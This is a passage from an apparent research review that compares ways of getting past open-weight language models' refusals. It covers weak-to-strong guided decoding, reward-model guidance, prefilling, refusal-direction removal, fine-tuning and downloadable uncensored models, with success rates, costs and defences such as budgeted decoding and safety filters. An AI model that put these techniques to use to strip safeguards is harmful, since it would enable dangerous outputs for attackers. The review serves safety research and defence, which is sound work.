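Wang and colleagues used the strictest test of the three studies, since people reviewed the classifier's decisions and empty agreement didn't count. They also reported the lowest rates for Llama 2. The other studies used different requests, guides and targets, so their rates can't be ranked against one another.

### Tests on newer models

No published work appears to have repeated jailbreak value decoding or emulated disalignment on models from 2025 or 2026. Weak-to-strong guidance has a slightly longer record because Zhao and colleagues added a brief test on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, in which a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guide raised the success rate on MaliciousInstruct above 95%.

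Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from 2025. For each target, they used a smaller chat model from the same developer and a public version of that smaller model whose refusals others had removed. They tested 200 requests from each of two standard sets of harmful prompts. A trained classifier judged success, a stricter test than matching phrases.

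On gpt-oss-120b, plain weak-to-strong guidance succeeded less than 30% of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute this resistance to OpenAI's more advanced safety training, which includes teaching the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A ratio between two small models can also be unreliable when the probabilities are tiny, as Mitchell and colleagues warned.

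Lu and colleagues therefore designed a new rule. It still uses multiplication to lower the probability of tokens that the small, non-refusing model disfavours, but for tokens that model favours, it adds to the target model's probability instead of multiplying it. This makes the rule less sensitive to tiny, badly estimated probabilities and lets the small model promote a token to which the target gives almost no probability.

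With this rule, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful replies as often as the unrefusing small model did alone, but no more often. The attack is therefore useful only if the larger model makes the replies better.

These tests do not cover today's leading open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. In a related experiment on a hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) altered token probabilities with a small trained add-on. A GPT model rated the resulting responses 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness.

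### What the target adds to its guide

Zhao and colleagues argue that the large model makes the responses more harmful than those the fine-tuned guide produces alone. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave the guide's own responses an average harm rating of 3.47, compared with 3.84 for the guided 13-billion-parameter model and 4.07 for the guided 70-billion-parameter model. On MaliciousInstruct, the ratings were 3.66, 4.09 and 4.22.

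Some of that increase may come from the guidance rather than the larger model. Zhao and colleagues used a guidance strength above 1, which exaggerates the difference between the two small models and, they suggest, amplifies harm. Applying the same guidance to the small chat model would have separated the two effects, but they don't report doing this. The difference between the two guided models is more informative because both had the same guide. It is only 0.23 points on one dataset and 0.13 on the other.

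A higher harm rating doesn't necessarily mean a more capable answer. In Zhao and colleagues' example of increased harm, GPT-4 rated the small model's response on tax fraud a 4 and the large model's a 5. The excerpt they print from the large model's response contains little beyond the observation that people file false returns or fail to file at all.

The small and large models' responses shared few phrases, with an overlap of about 0.16 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers conclude that the large model was not simply copying. But the responses were similar in meaning, scoring 0.79 to 0.87 on a separate measure. The low overlap in phrases is also weak evidence without a comparison between two responses from the same model to the same question, since those would differ in wording too.

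A test with checkable answers can settle more. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) separates how often an attack gets past a refusal from how often the resulting answer is correct. It defines the tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that the attack destroys, counting only the questions that the attacked model answers:

tax = 1 − (accuracy on answered questions) / (accuracy of the original model)

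If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and 60% of the answers it gives under attack are right, the tax is 25%. To measure the tax safely, researchers train a model to refuse harmless mathematics questions and then use attacks to try to make it answer them.

Lu and colleagues applied this test to a version of Llama 3.1 70B that refuses mathematics. They steered it with two 8-billion-parameter models, one that answered mathematics questions and one that refused them. The table shows the share of 300 competition problems at each level that each model answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong.

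| Difficulty | 8B helper alone | Guided 70B, ratio rule | Guided 70B, new rule | Original 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 73% | 79% | 70% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 26% | 19% | 22% |

At every level, the guided model solved clearly more problems than the helper and about as many as the original 70-billion-parameter model. The extra correct answers must have come from the large model, since the two small models could not solve those problems as reliably. With 300 problems, chance can shift a score by several points, so the guided model's small leads over the original are not good evidence that guidance improved its mathematics. On easier grade-school problems, the helper already scored 85% and the guided models 86% to 88%, which left little room for the larger model to raise the score.

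This is the clearest evidence that guided decoding can recover a large model's own abilities instead of just passing on the guide's. But the researchers had added the refusals themselves, using a light form of fine-tuning. Plain weak-to-strong guidance got past almost all of these refusals on grade-school problems, but mostly failed against gpt-oss-120b's refusals of harmful requests. No comparable test measures how accurate a model's answers on dangerous subjects are after guidance has overcome its developer's safety training.

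Attack prompts, a different technique from guided decoding, seem to reduce performance less in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under 28 such attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort.

In the mathematics test, Lu and colleagues also compared guiding the whole response with guiding only its opening, which should be enough if refusals depend only on the opening words. With the ratio rule at the same strength, they got a final answer to 84% of level 5 problems when they guided the whole response and 66% when they guided only the opening. Correct answers fell from 26% to 13%. Lu and colleagues note that long solutions often hit the length limit, so not all of the missing answers were refusals.

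## Can guidance toward ordinary goals weaken safety by accident?

Those experiments deliberately used guides that favoured harmful answers or answers that did not refuse. An operator who only wants more helpful text could also weaken refusals accidentally if the reward model gives refusals low scores for being unhelpful.

### Why a helpfulness reward can favour compliance

A reward model that doesn't measure harm can still give refusals low scores. Suppose it scores responses only on how fully they do what the user asked. A full answer gets 1 and a refusal gets 0, whether the request is for a cake recipe or a phishing email. If the target model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, guidance with β = 0.25 raises that to about 53%, the same increase as for informal answers in the earlier example. Best-of-100 returns a harmful answer whenever at least one of the hundred draws complies,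 which happens 87% of the time.

The same reward does much less damage when the model refuses more reliably. If the model complies once in a million attempts, guidance with β = 0.25 raises the rate to about one in 18,000, and best-of-100 raises it to one in 10,000. Some rewards don't favour compliance. A reward for formal wording, for example, may score a polite refusal as highly as an answer.

### How reward models score refusals

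In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested how much the training data matters. They trained reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, on its harmlessness part, or on both. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the higher score to the response the benchmark counts as correct.

| Request and correct response | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
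|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive request, refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Harmless request that resembles a harmful one, answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The helpfulness-only models almost always preferred compliance with a dangerous request, although nobody had trained them to favour harm. The harmlessness-only models preferred refusal for almost every request. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not reliably fix either problem. Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. When they copied those neurons' activity into the model trained on both goals, activity from the helpfulness-only model and activity from the harmlessness-only model tended to push its safety-test scores in opposite directions.

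These were small models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and the leading reward models do much better. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, tests whether they favour refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain similar trigger words. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the safety test harder by comparing one refusal with three compliant answers, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. The 21 leading models, some of them general chat models used as judges, ranked the refusal first for 88% to 97% of prompts.

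An operator who picks one of these reward models for its overall quality will therefore usually strengthen refusals. But for the remaining 3% to 12% of prompts, at least one of the three compliant answers outscored the refusal, and best-of-N may sample many more compliant answers. Some of these failures may be minor, since the prompts include requests such as how to build a homemade tattoo gun.

The choice of training data matters for larger reward models too. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two general collections of preferences. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, switching from one collection to the other changed the safety score by five to nine percentage points.

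A reward model with a good benchmark score may still weaken refusals when it guides decoding. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between overall benchmark score and performance in best-of-16 sampling, but they measured that performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, not on harmful requests. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reliable reward models are under realistic changes to their input, found nearly all of the tested models fragile on the safety questions in two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

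These benchmarks also compare finished responses, so they don't test how well a reward model scores unfinished text, which tokenwise guidance requires. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still used RewardBench and RM-Bench to assess reward models in November 2026.

### What happened to a safety-trained model

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, guided two 7-billion-parameter models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing safety. Alpaca-7B had no dedicated safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 did. One model scored helpfulness, and a separate cost model scored harm as each response was generated. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total harm score was at most 10.

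The comparison covers Best-of-N and ARGS, both described earlier, and two other guidance methods, beam search and RE-Control. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the best. RE-Control uses a small value network to adjust the model's internal signals. The penalised versions subtract a weighted harm score from the reward.

| Method | Alpaca reward | Alpaca safety rate | Beaver reward | Beaver safety rate |
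|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.15 | 29.5% | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| RE-Control, reward only | 6.20 | 29.5% | 5.90 | 75.9% |
| ARGS, reward only | 6.74 | 28.2% | 6.72 | 78.5% |
| RE-Control, penalised | 6.19 | 29.7% | 5.91 | 75.9% |
| ARGS, penalised | 3.21 | 75.8% | 2.26 | 81.0% |
| Best-of-200, penalised | 5.25 | 54.2% | 6.61 | 85.8% |
| Beam search, penalised | 6.58 | 50.2% | 8.63 | 87.4% |

Beaver, the safety-trained model, did not become less safe by this measure. RE-Control barely changed either model. ARGS raised Beaver's reward, and its safety rate rose by 2.6 points. Alpaca's safety rate fell by 1.3 points under ARGS, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

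The rise for Beaver is not clear evidence of safer text either. Its average cost moved slightly in the harmful direction, from −2.89 to −2.59. The safety rate depends on a running total, so a response that stops early is less likely to exceed the budget. Ji and colleagues note that the penalised version of ARGS mostly gave very short answers, and some of the examples they print are barely grammatical.

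Ji and colleagues always included a safety term when they used best-of-N and beam search, so those results cannot show whether guidance toward ordinary goals is dangerous. The remaining evidence comes from two reward-only methods, tested with one reward model on one safety-trained target, which is too little to rule out accidental damage.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tests best-of-N selection with a helpfulness reward alone. It uses 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models that were tuned to follow instructions but had no dedicated safety training. A separate cost model scored the responses selected from the Llama model as highly harmful. However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses differed little from its ratings of those selected with a safety penalty.

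The paper attributes the disagreement to GPT-4o-mini rating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from the specialised reward and cost models. Whichever evaluation is right, the experiment tested a model with little safety training, so it does not show that a helpfulness reward can undo a trained refusal.

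### Keeping a response within a harm budget

A weighted penalty lets a high reward make up for harm. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 9 and a cost of 12, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4. With a weight of 0.2 on cost, the first candidate scores 6.6 and the second 5.2, so the more harmful one is chosen. InferenceGuard, the method Ji and colleagues propose, sets a budget for cost instead. With a budget of 10, the second candidate is chosen however high the first one's reward.

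The software starts each response with the full budget and subtracts the cost of the text as the model generates it. The target model generates 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each. The software gives a large penalty to candidates that have used up the budget and ranks the others by reward. It keeps the best quarter, and the model continues from those. If every candidate fails, the software tries again and blocks the tokens that the failed candidates used at the same positions.

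In one version, a critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters helps rank unfinished responses. It uses the target model's internal signals to predict whether each response will finish within the budget and what reward it will earn.

| Method with a budget | Alpaca reward | Alpaca safety rate | Beaver reward | Beaver safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-200 | 7.51 | 60.1% | 9.01 | 97.8% |
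| Beam search | 8.29 | 58.9% | 10.31 | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 10.27 | 100% |

Switching from a penalty to a budget improved both reward and safety for best-of-200 and beam search. InferenceGuard with the critic was even safer, but it took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 without guidance, and 39 seconds on Beaver, compared with 1.2.

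The words "almost surely safe" in the paper's title refer to a theorem about an ideal decoding rule. If exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, any chance of exceeding it makes the expected penalty infinite, so a rule with a finite expected penalty never exceeds the budget. A real search tries only a limited number of candidates, and 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget.

The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so that harm already counted cannot be cancelled. The cost model in the experiments does give negative scores, and if the software counts them, harmless sentences could offset harmful ones. The same cost model both steered the search and measured the results, so Beaver's 100% means that no response went over budget by that model's scoring, not that every response was shown to be harmless.

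### Calculating the price of harm

Lagrangian reward augmentation keeps a weighted penalty but calculates the weight. It starts from the usual objective of guided decoding and adds a limit, τ, on the average cost:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

A standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price, λ, for each unit of cost. The reward becomes r − λc, and the solution has the same form as before:

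q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β )

Raising λ never increases the average harm score, so the software can find the lowest sufficient value of λ by binary search. It estimates the average score at each value by reweighting responses that the unguided model gave to a small set of prompts. Harmful answers too rare to appear in that sample won't affect the estimate.

In the example of a model that complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, suppose harmful answers have a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and refusals have 0 for both. With β = 0.25 and no penalty, guidance raises compliance to 53%. To hold compliance at 5%, the penalty weight λ must be about 0.76. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels the reward and compliance stays at 2%.

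In tests of best-of-N, the calculated weight (0.6 for the Llama model) met the cost limit, while lower weights exceeded it and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. By the specialised models' scores, the responses were more helpful than those from SafeDPO, a method that trains the model for safety, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, another training method, gave the best balance overall.

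The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a few very harmful responses can pass if the others are harmless enough. It is also exact only when the software samples whole responses; in tokenwise guidance, the calculated weight is a reasonable setting but guarantees nothing. The specialised models scored the Llama model's text as more harmless but less helpful under all three tokenwise methods tested than without guidance.

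### Filtering out tokens that lead to unsafe text

The filter designed by Einbinder and colleagues needs no reward for helpfulness. A small network reads the target model's internal signals and estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. The software draws several candidate tokens from the target model's probabilities and accepts the first whose estimate reaches a threshold. If none does, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

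The earlier figure of 5% for unnecessary interference can be derived by counting responses. It assumed exact estimates, a threshold of 0.3 and a model that answers safely 90% of the time. When a response first falls below the threshold, its chance of ending unsafely is more than 70%. Only 100 of every 1,000 responses end unsafely, so at most about 143 can ever fall below the threshold. At most 43 of those end safely, which is less than 5% of the 900 safe responses.

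| Dataset | Unguided, harmless | Controlled decoding, harmless | Filter, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

These figures come from the noise experiment described earlier, before the researchers added any noise. The filter's lead over controlled decoding is clearly larger than chance variation only on PKU-SafeRLHF, and controlled decoding ran at a low guidance strength. In wider tests across several strengths, the filter kept the text closer to the unguided model's than three other guidance methods did, with a similar or better balance between safety and helpfulness.

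### Safeguards that a user can switch off

All three remedies depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the software. A user can defeat them by setting a very large budget, a price of zero or a threshold of zero, or can run the downloaded model without them. Flexible guidance makes this especially easy. *GenARM* (2024) lets the user adjust the weights on goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness for each use, without retraining the target model. An operator who wants a careful assistant can raise the weight on harmlessness, but another user can set it to zero.

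A scorer that predicts whether a partial response will become harmful can also be used to steer decoding either away from harm or towards it. Jailbreak value decoding used such a scorer to increase harm. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that model providers release reliable safety classifiers for public use. This would help well-meaning users protect themselves, but it would also save an attacker the work of training a scorer.

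## How does guided decoding compare with other ways of removing refusals?

An attacker who has a model's weights can get past its refusals without any scorer or guide. One way is prefilling, which sets the opening words of a response before the model starts to write. Refusal-direction removal suppresses the internal signal linked to refusal, and fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of compliance. An attacker can also download an uncensored model, whose refusals someone else has already removed. Guided decoding makes the release of a model riskier only if it works where these methods fail, needs fewer resources or gives better answers.

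### Prefilling and the number of attempts

Struppek and colleagues, at the research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they tried 115 openings, made up of five versions of each of 23 kinds. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one opening led to an answer that met their strict two-judge standard.

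By that measure, success was close to 100% for most of the large recent models, including at least 99% for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with a success rate of 75%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got a very different result in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Using one fixed opening for every request raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful answers only from 13% to 20%.

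The number of attempts explains much of this gap. If each of 115 openings had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one would work 99% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but repetition clearly matters, because most Llama 3 models had high success rates after 115 attempts even without prefilling. The wording of the opening also matters. In Struppek and colleagues' tests on six large models, generic expressions of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, even with five versions to try, while the best kind of opening averaged 73.7%.

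The two studies also measured success differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Kuo and colleagues used a single judge model that gave a yes-or-no verdict. FAR.AI used a stricter standard, which should have lowered its rates, so the difference in standards can't explain why they were higher.

In the FAR.AI study, several reasoning models wrote harmful content in their reasoning before the answer, then refused in the answer itself. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions.

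Prefilling can also make a model less capable. The general-purpose openings that worked on gpt-oss-120b made it skip its reasoning stage, and almost all of them lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, from 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening tailored to that model succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests and lowered its accuracy by only 4.8 points. With most openings, the Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on the same problems.

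Zhao and colleagues describe their weak-to-strong guidance as an automated form of prefilling, because the small models mostly influence the first words and the large model then continues alone. They argue that with guidance, the attacker doesn't have to write a suitable opening for every request. But Struppek and colleagues automated that step too, using a ready-made uncensored model to write most of the openings. Guidance may still achieve more than a fixed opening when a model starts refusing again later, as Lu and colleagues' mathematics test suggested.

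### Removing the refusal signal

One fixed opening raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to 20%, while refusal-direction removal raised it to 85% on the same requests. This comparison is also uneven, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 different edits and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. On a version of the model hardened against fine-tuning, a single edit selected on separate requests still succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for all 96.

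The most recent test, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), compared older and newer releases from four model families. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. The table gives the lowest refusal rate that any of the main editing methods achieved.

| Older and newer release | Older, original | Older, edited | Newer, original | Newer, edited |
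|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Results varied widely between methods, and one edit of Gemma 4 31B did not lower its refusal rate. When Young repeated the edits on the two smallest models, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points, so several differences in the table may be due to chance.

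Other people's edits sometimes worked better. Public modified versions of Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, and their average ability scores stayed within one point of the originals'.

A second classifier rated 75.1% of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful. Neither judge checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

Most measurements show little loss of ability. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Kuo and colleagues' edited Llama model scored 67.0%, down from 68.0%. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports changes of at most 2.1 points on the same test for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

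Results on harder tests are less reassuring for an attacker. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that four reasoning models generally did worse on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning questions after the edit. Short multiple-choice questions may not reveal damage that builds up over a long chain of reasoning. Some edits also do much more harm than others. One variant that Young tested separately lowered Gemma 4 31B's average ability by 21.4 points.

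Struppek and colleagues compared the quality of harmful answers from edited models with that of answers obtained by prefilling. They took each method's best answer to each request and used GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. GPT-5.2 chose the edited model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. The edited Qwen models led even though prefilling had many more attempts from which to take its best answer. The comparison did not include guided decoding.

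### Fine-tuning

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful fine-tuning can make a model without ruining its general abilities. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. It then kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

The three strongest kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.81 and 0.84 on a harmful-compliance scale from 0 to 1. Every model, including five with added defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74. A smaller trial on Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 with a few dozen training examples.

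The limit on lost ability was important. Without it, the configuration that made Qwen3 8B most compliant also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. An attacker who measured only the refusal rate could choose such a configuration without noticing the lost accuracy.

The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues also includes an attack that alters a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this attack increased harmfulness much less than fine-tuning did. The benchmark doesn't cover guided decoding, which is a different method.

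*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning and refusal-direction removal on the same models. The original Llama 3 models mostly complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal-direction removal had almost no effect on that measure. Neither method changed accuracy much on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the loss in answer quality from fine-tuning.

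That accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. An attacker who gets past refusals therefore gains more from a larger model, whichever method they use.

Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with guided decoding on Llama 2 13B. On AdvBench, the fine-tuned model avoided listed refusal phrases in 93.7% of responses and the guided model in 99.4%. Their harm scores, assigned by a reward model, were similar at 3.73 and 3.85. On MaliciousInstruct, the fine-tuned model scored 3.47 for harm and the guided model 4.29. By these measures, guided decoding matched or beat fine-tuning on a 2023 model, but they didn't test in this comparison whether the answers were correct.

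### What guidance costs to run

An attacker needs to fine-tune a model or remove its refusal direction only once, and the model then runs at its normal speed, whereas guided decoding adds computation to every token the model generates.

The extra compute needed for log-ratio guidance depends on the size of the guide models relative to the target. Zhao and colleagues calculate that two 7-billion-parameter guides add about 20% to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter target, because together they have a fifth as many parameters. Two 1.3-billion-parameter guides add only 3.7%, though the attack succeeded less often with such a small guide. The same 7-billion-parameter guides would more than double the compute of a 13-billion-parameter target. All three models also have to fit in memory, or the software must keep swapping them in and out.

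A reward model that scores each candidate token separately requires far more computation. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores ten candidates at every step for a 70-billion-parameter target, its ten runs take about as much computation as one run of the target, so the total roughly doubles. Scoring all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would add about 3,200 times the target's own computation. These estimates assume that the software reuses its earlier calculations, and they are in line with Rashid and colleagues' figure for a smaller reward model.

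A scorer that rates the whole vocabulary in one run avoids most of this extra computation, but the attacker first has to find or train one. Guided decoding also takes more technical skill than running a modified model, because the attacker needs guide models that share the target's vocabulary and software that combines several models at each decoding step.

### Uncensored models in circulation

Many attackers will not need to remove refusals themselves. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, with the refusal direction removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Automated tools can make such a model in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist but that anyone with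 a $400 laptop can now do it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a wider count that includes fine-tuned models. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers released about 89 originals a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The copies are on separate accounts and sites, so a model remains available after its original is deleted.

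10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended uncensored models. It used a language model to classify them, and 25% were labelled explicitly malicious, but nobody checked the model's accuracy against human labels.

Estimates of how many people download these models are less reliable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, including 25 with more than a million. However, the paper counted any model without safeguards, including ordinary base models such as Mistral 7B, which had more than 19 million downloads, about a tenth of the implied total.

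Download counts are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, explains that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the counts, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of people is counted once. The counts therefore show that uncensored models are popular and easy to get, but they do not measure how many people use them to cause harm.

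Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found that more than half of the uncensored models in the study came in a format designed for consumer hardware. According to 10a Labs' account of the same study, the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### How much risk guidance adds

The table compares the options for someone who already has the weights of an ordinary open-weight model.

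| Method | Preparation | Extra models while running | Extra compute | Measured effect on ability | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by two small models | Find or fine-tune a guide and set up special software | Two | About 20% for 7B guides and a 70B target | No clear loss in one mathematics test | Other targets with a compatible vocabulary |
| Guidance by a reward model | Find or train a scorer and set up special software | One | About 100% for ten candidates, a 7B scorer and a 70B target | Strong guidance can garble text | Other targets, with less certain results |
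| Prefilling | Write openings, or have a model write them | None | Little per attempt, but may need many attempts | From no loss to 54 points on mathematics | Some openings work on many models |
| Refusal-direction removal | Run an automated tool | None | None | Usually a few points or less, with larger losses in some cases | Permanent, and others can copy the result |
| Fine-tuning | Collect examples and train the model | None | None | Varies from small to severe | Permanent, and others can copy the result |
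| Ready-made uncensored model | Download it | None | None | Depends on how its maker removed the refusals | Anyone can download it |

For ordinary open-weight models, guided decoding appears to add little risk. Its most effective form needs a small model that doesn't refuse, so someone must already have removed the refusals from a related model. That person could usually do the same to the target. Guidance avoids the expense of fine-tuning a large model, but so does refusal-direction removal. Dombrowski and colleagues say their software can apply either method to models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end processors.

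The results on gpt-oss-120b also favour the simpler methods. In Lu and colleagues' tests, plain weak-to-strong guidance succeeded less than 30% of the time, and their improved rule only matched the small unrefusing model's rate. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to 98.3% of requests from an uncensored version of gpt-oss-120b, with five attempts per request. The two studies used different requests and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between plain guidance and the uncensored model.

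Guidance has an advantage when an attacker can run a model but can't easily modify it. Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply refusal-direction removal to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on their hardware, although they did fine-tune a compressed version. Guidance would also have this advantage on a hosted service that exposes full token probabilities. One pair of guides can also steer several target models, but this saves little effort when uncensored versions of those models are already available.

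The main reason to take guided decoding seriously is that it may get around tamper-resistant safeguards, many of which aim only to stop fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues point out that these defences assume an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour, even though pretraining has already given it much of the relevant knowledge. Their attacks on hardened models support this reasoning, but those attacks used refusal-direction removal and prefilling rather than guided decoding. An attacker facing such a defence could therefore try those simpler methods first.

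Guided decoding would matter more for a model that resisted all the simpler attacks, because no working uncensored copies of it would be available. The attacker would still need guides with a compatible vocabulary, but the guides wouldn't need to share the target's defences, so they could come from older models in the same family.

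## Can refusals be trained to withstand guided decoding?

To withstand all the simpler attacks, a model would need refusals that do not depend on the first few words of its response. Researchers have tried several ways of training such refusals, but most of their tests do not include guided decoding.

### What the training has to achieve

Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, and let h_≤k be its first k tokens. The probability of the whole answer is

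p(h|x) = p(h_≤k | x) · p(h_>k | x, h_≤k)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first k tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest given those tokens. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which the first token has probability zero and everything after it has probability one. The model never gives the answer on its own, but it always completes the answer once someone supplies the first token. Qi and colleagues propose training that keeps the second factor low for every k, or at least up to a large k.

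An operator would have to guide such a model through its whole answer, not just the opening. As the earlier comparison of five tokens with 300 showed, this takes far more guidance and leaves many more chances for a mistake. If the guide also has to choose most of the words, the answer will be little better than what the guide could write alone. The hope is that the text becomes incoherent before it becomes useful. This argument is theoretical, and the main tests of these defences count harmful answers without measuring how their quality changes as guidance gets stronger.

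Training a model to give harmful continuations low probability at every position may not be enough to withstand guided decoding. Suppose that, halfway through a harmful answer, the model gives 98% probability to tokens that begin a refusal, 1.6% to a correct next step and 0.4% to a wrong one. A guide that only detects refusals can lower the probability of the refusal tokens without favouring either of the other two. The correct step is still four times as likely as the wrong one, so the answer still draws on the model's knowledge.

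Such a guide would have to suppress refusal tokens strongly. Cutting their weight by a factor of 10,000 leaves a 0.5% chance of a refusal at each token, or a 77% chance of at least one over 300 tokens. A factor of a million reduces that to 1.5%. But the guide would need no knowledge of the subject. To stop it, training would also have to make the model less able to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, which is closer to removing knowledge than to teaching refusal.

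In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of tokens has a large effect on refusals. They compared Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in the instruct model, such as "cannot" and "but". Raising the logits of those tokens in the base model cut its rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. However, the base model rarely refused to begin with, so the test doesn't show how much blocking would weaken refusals in the instruct model.

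### Teaching a model to stop partway through

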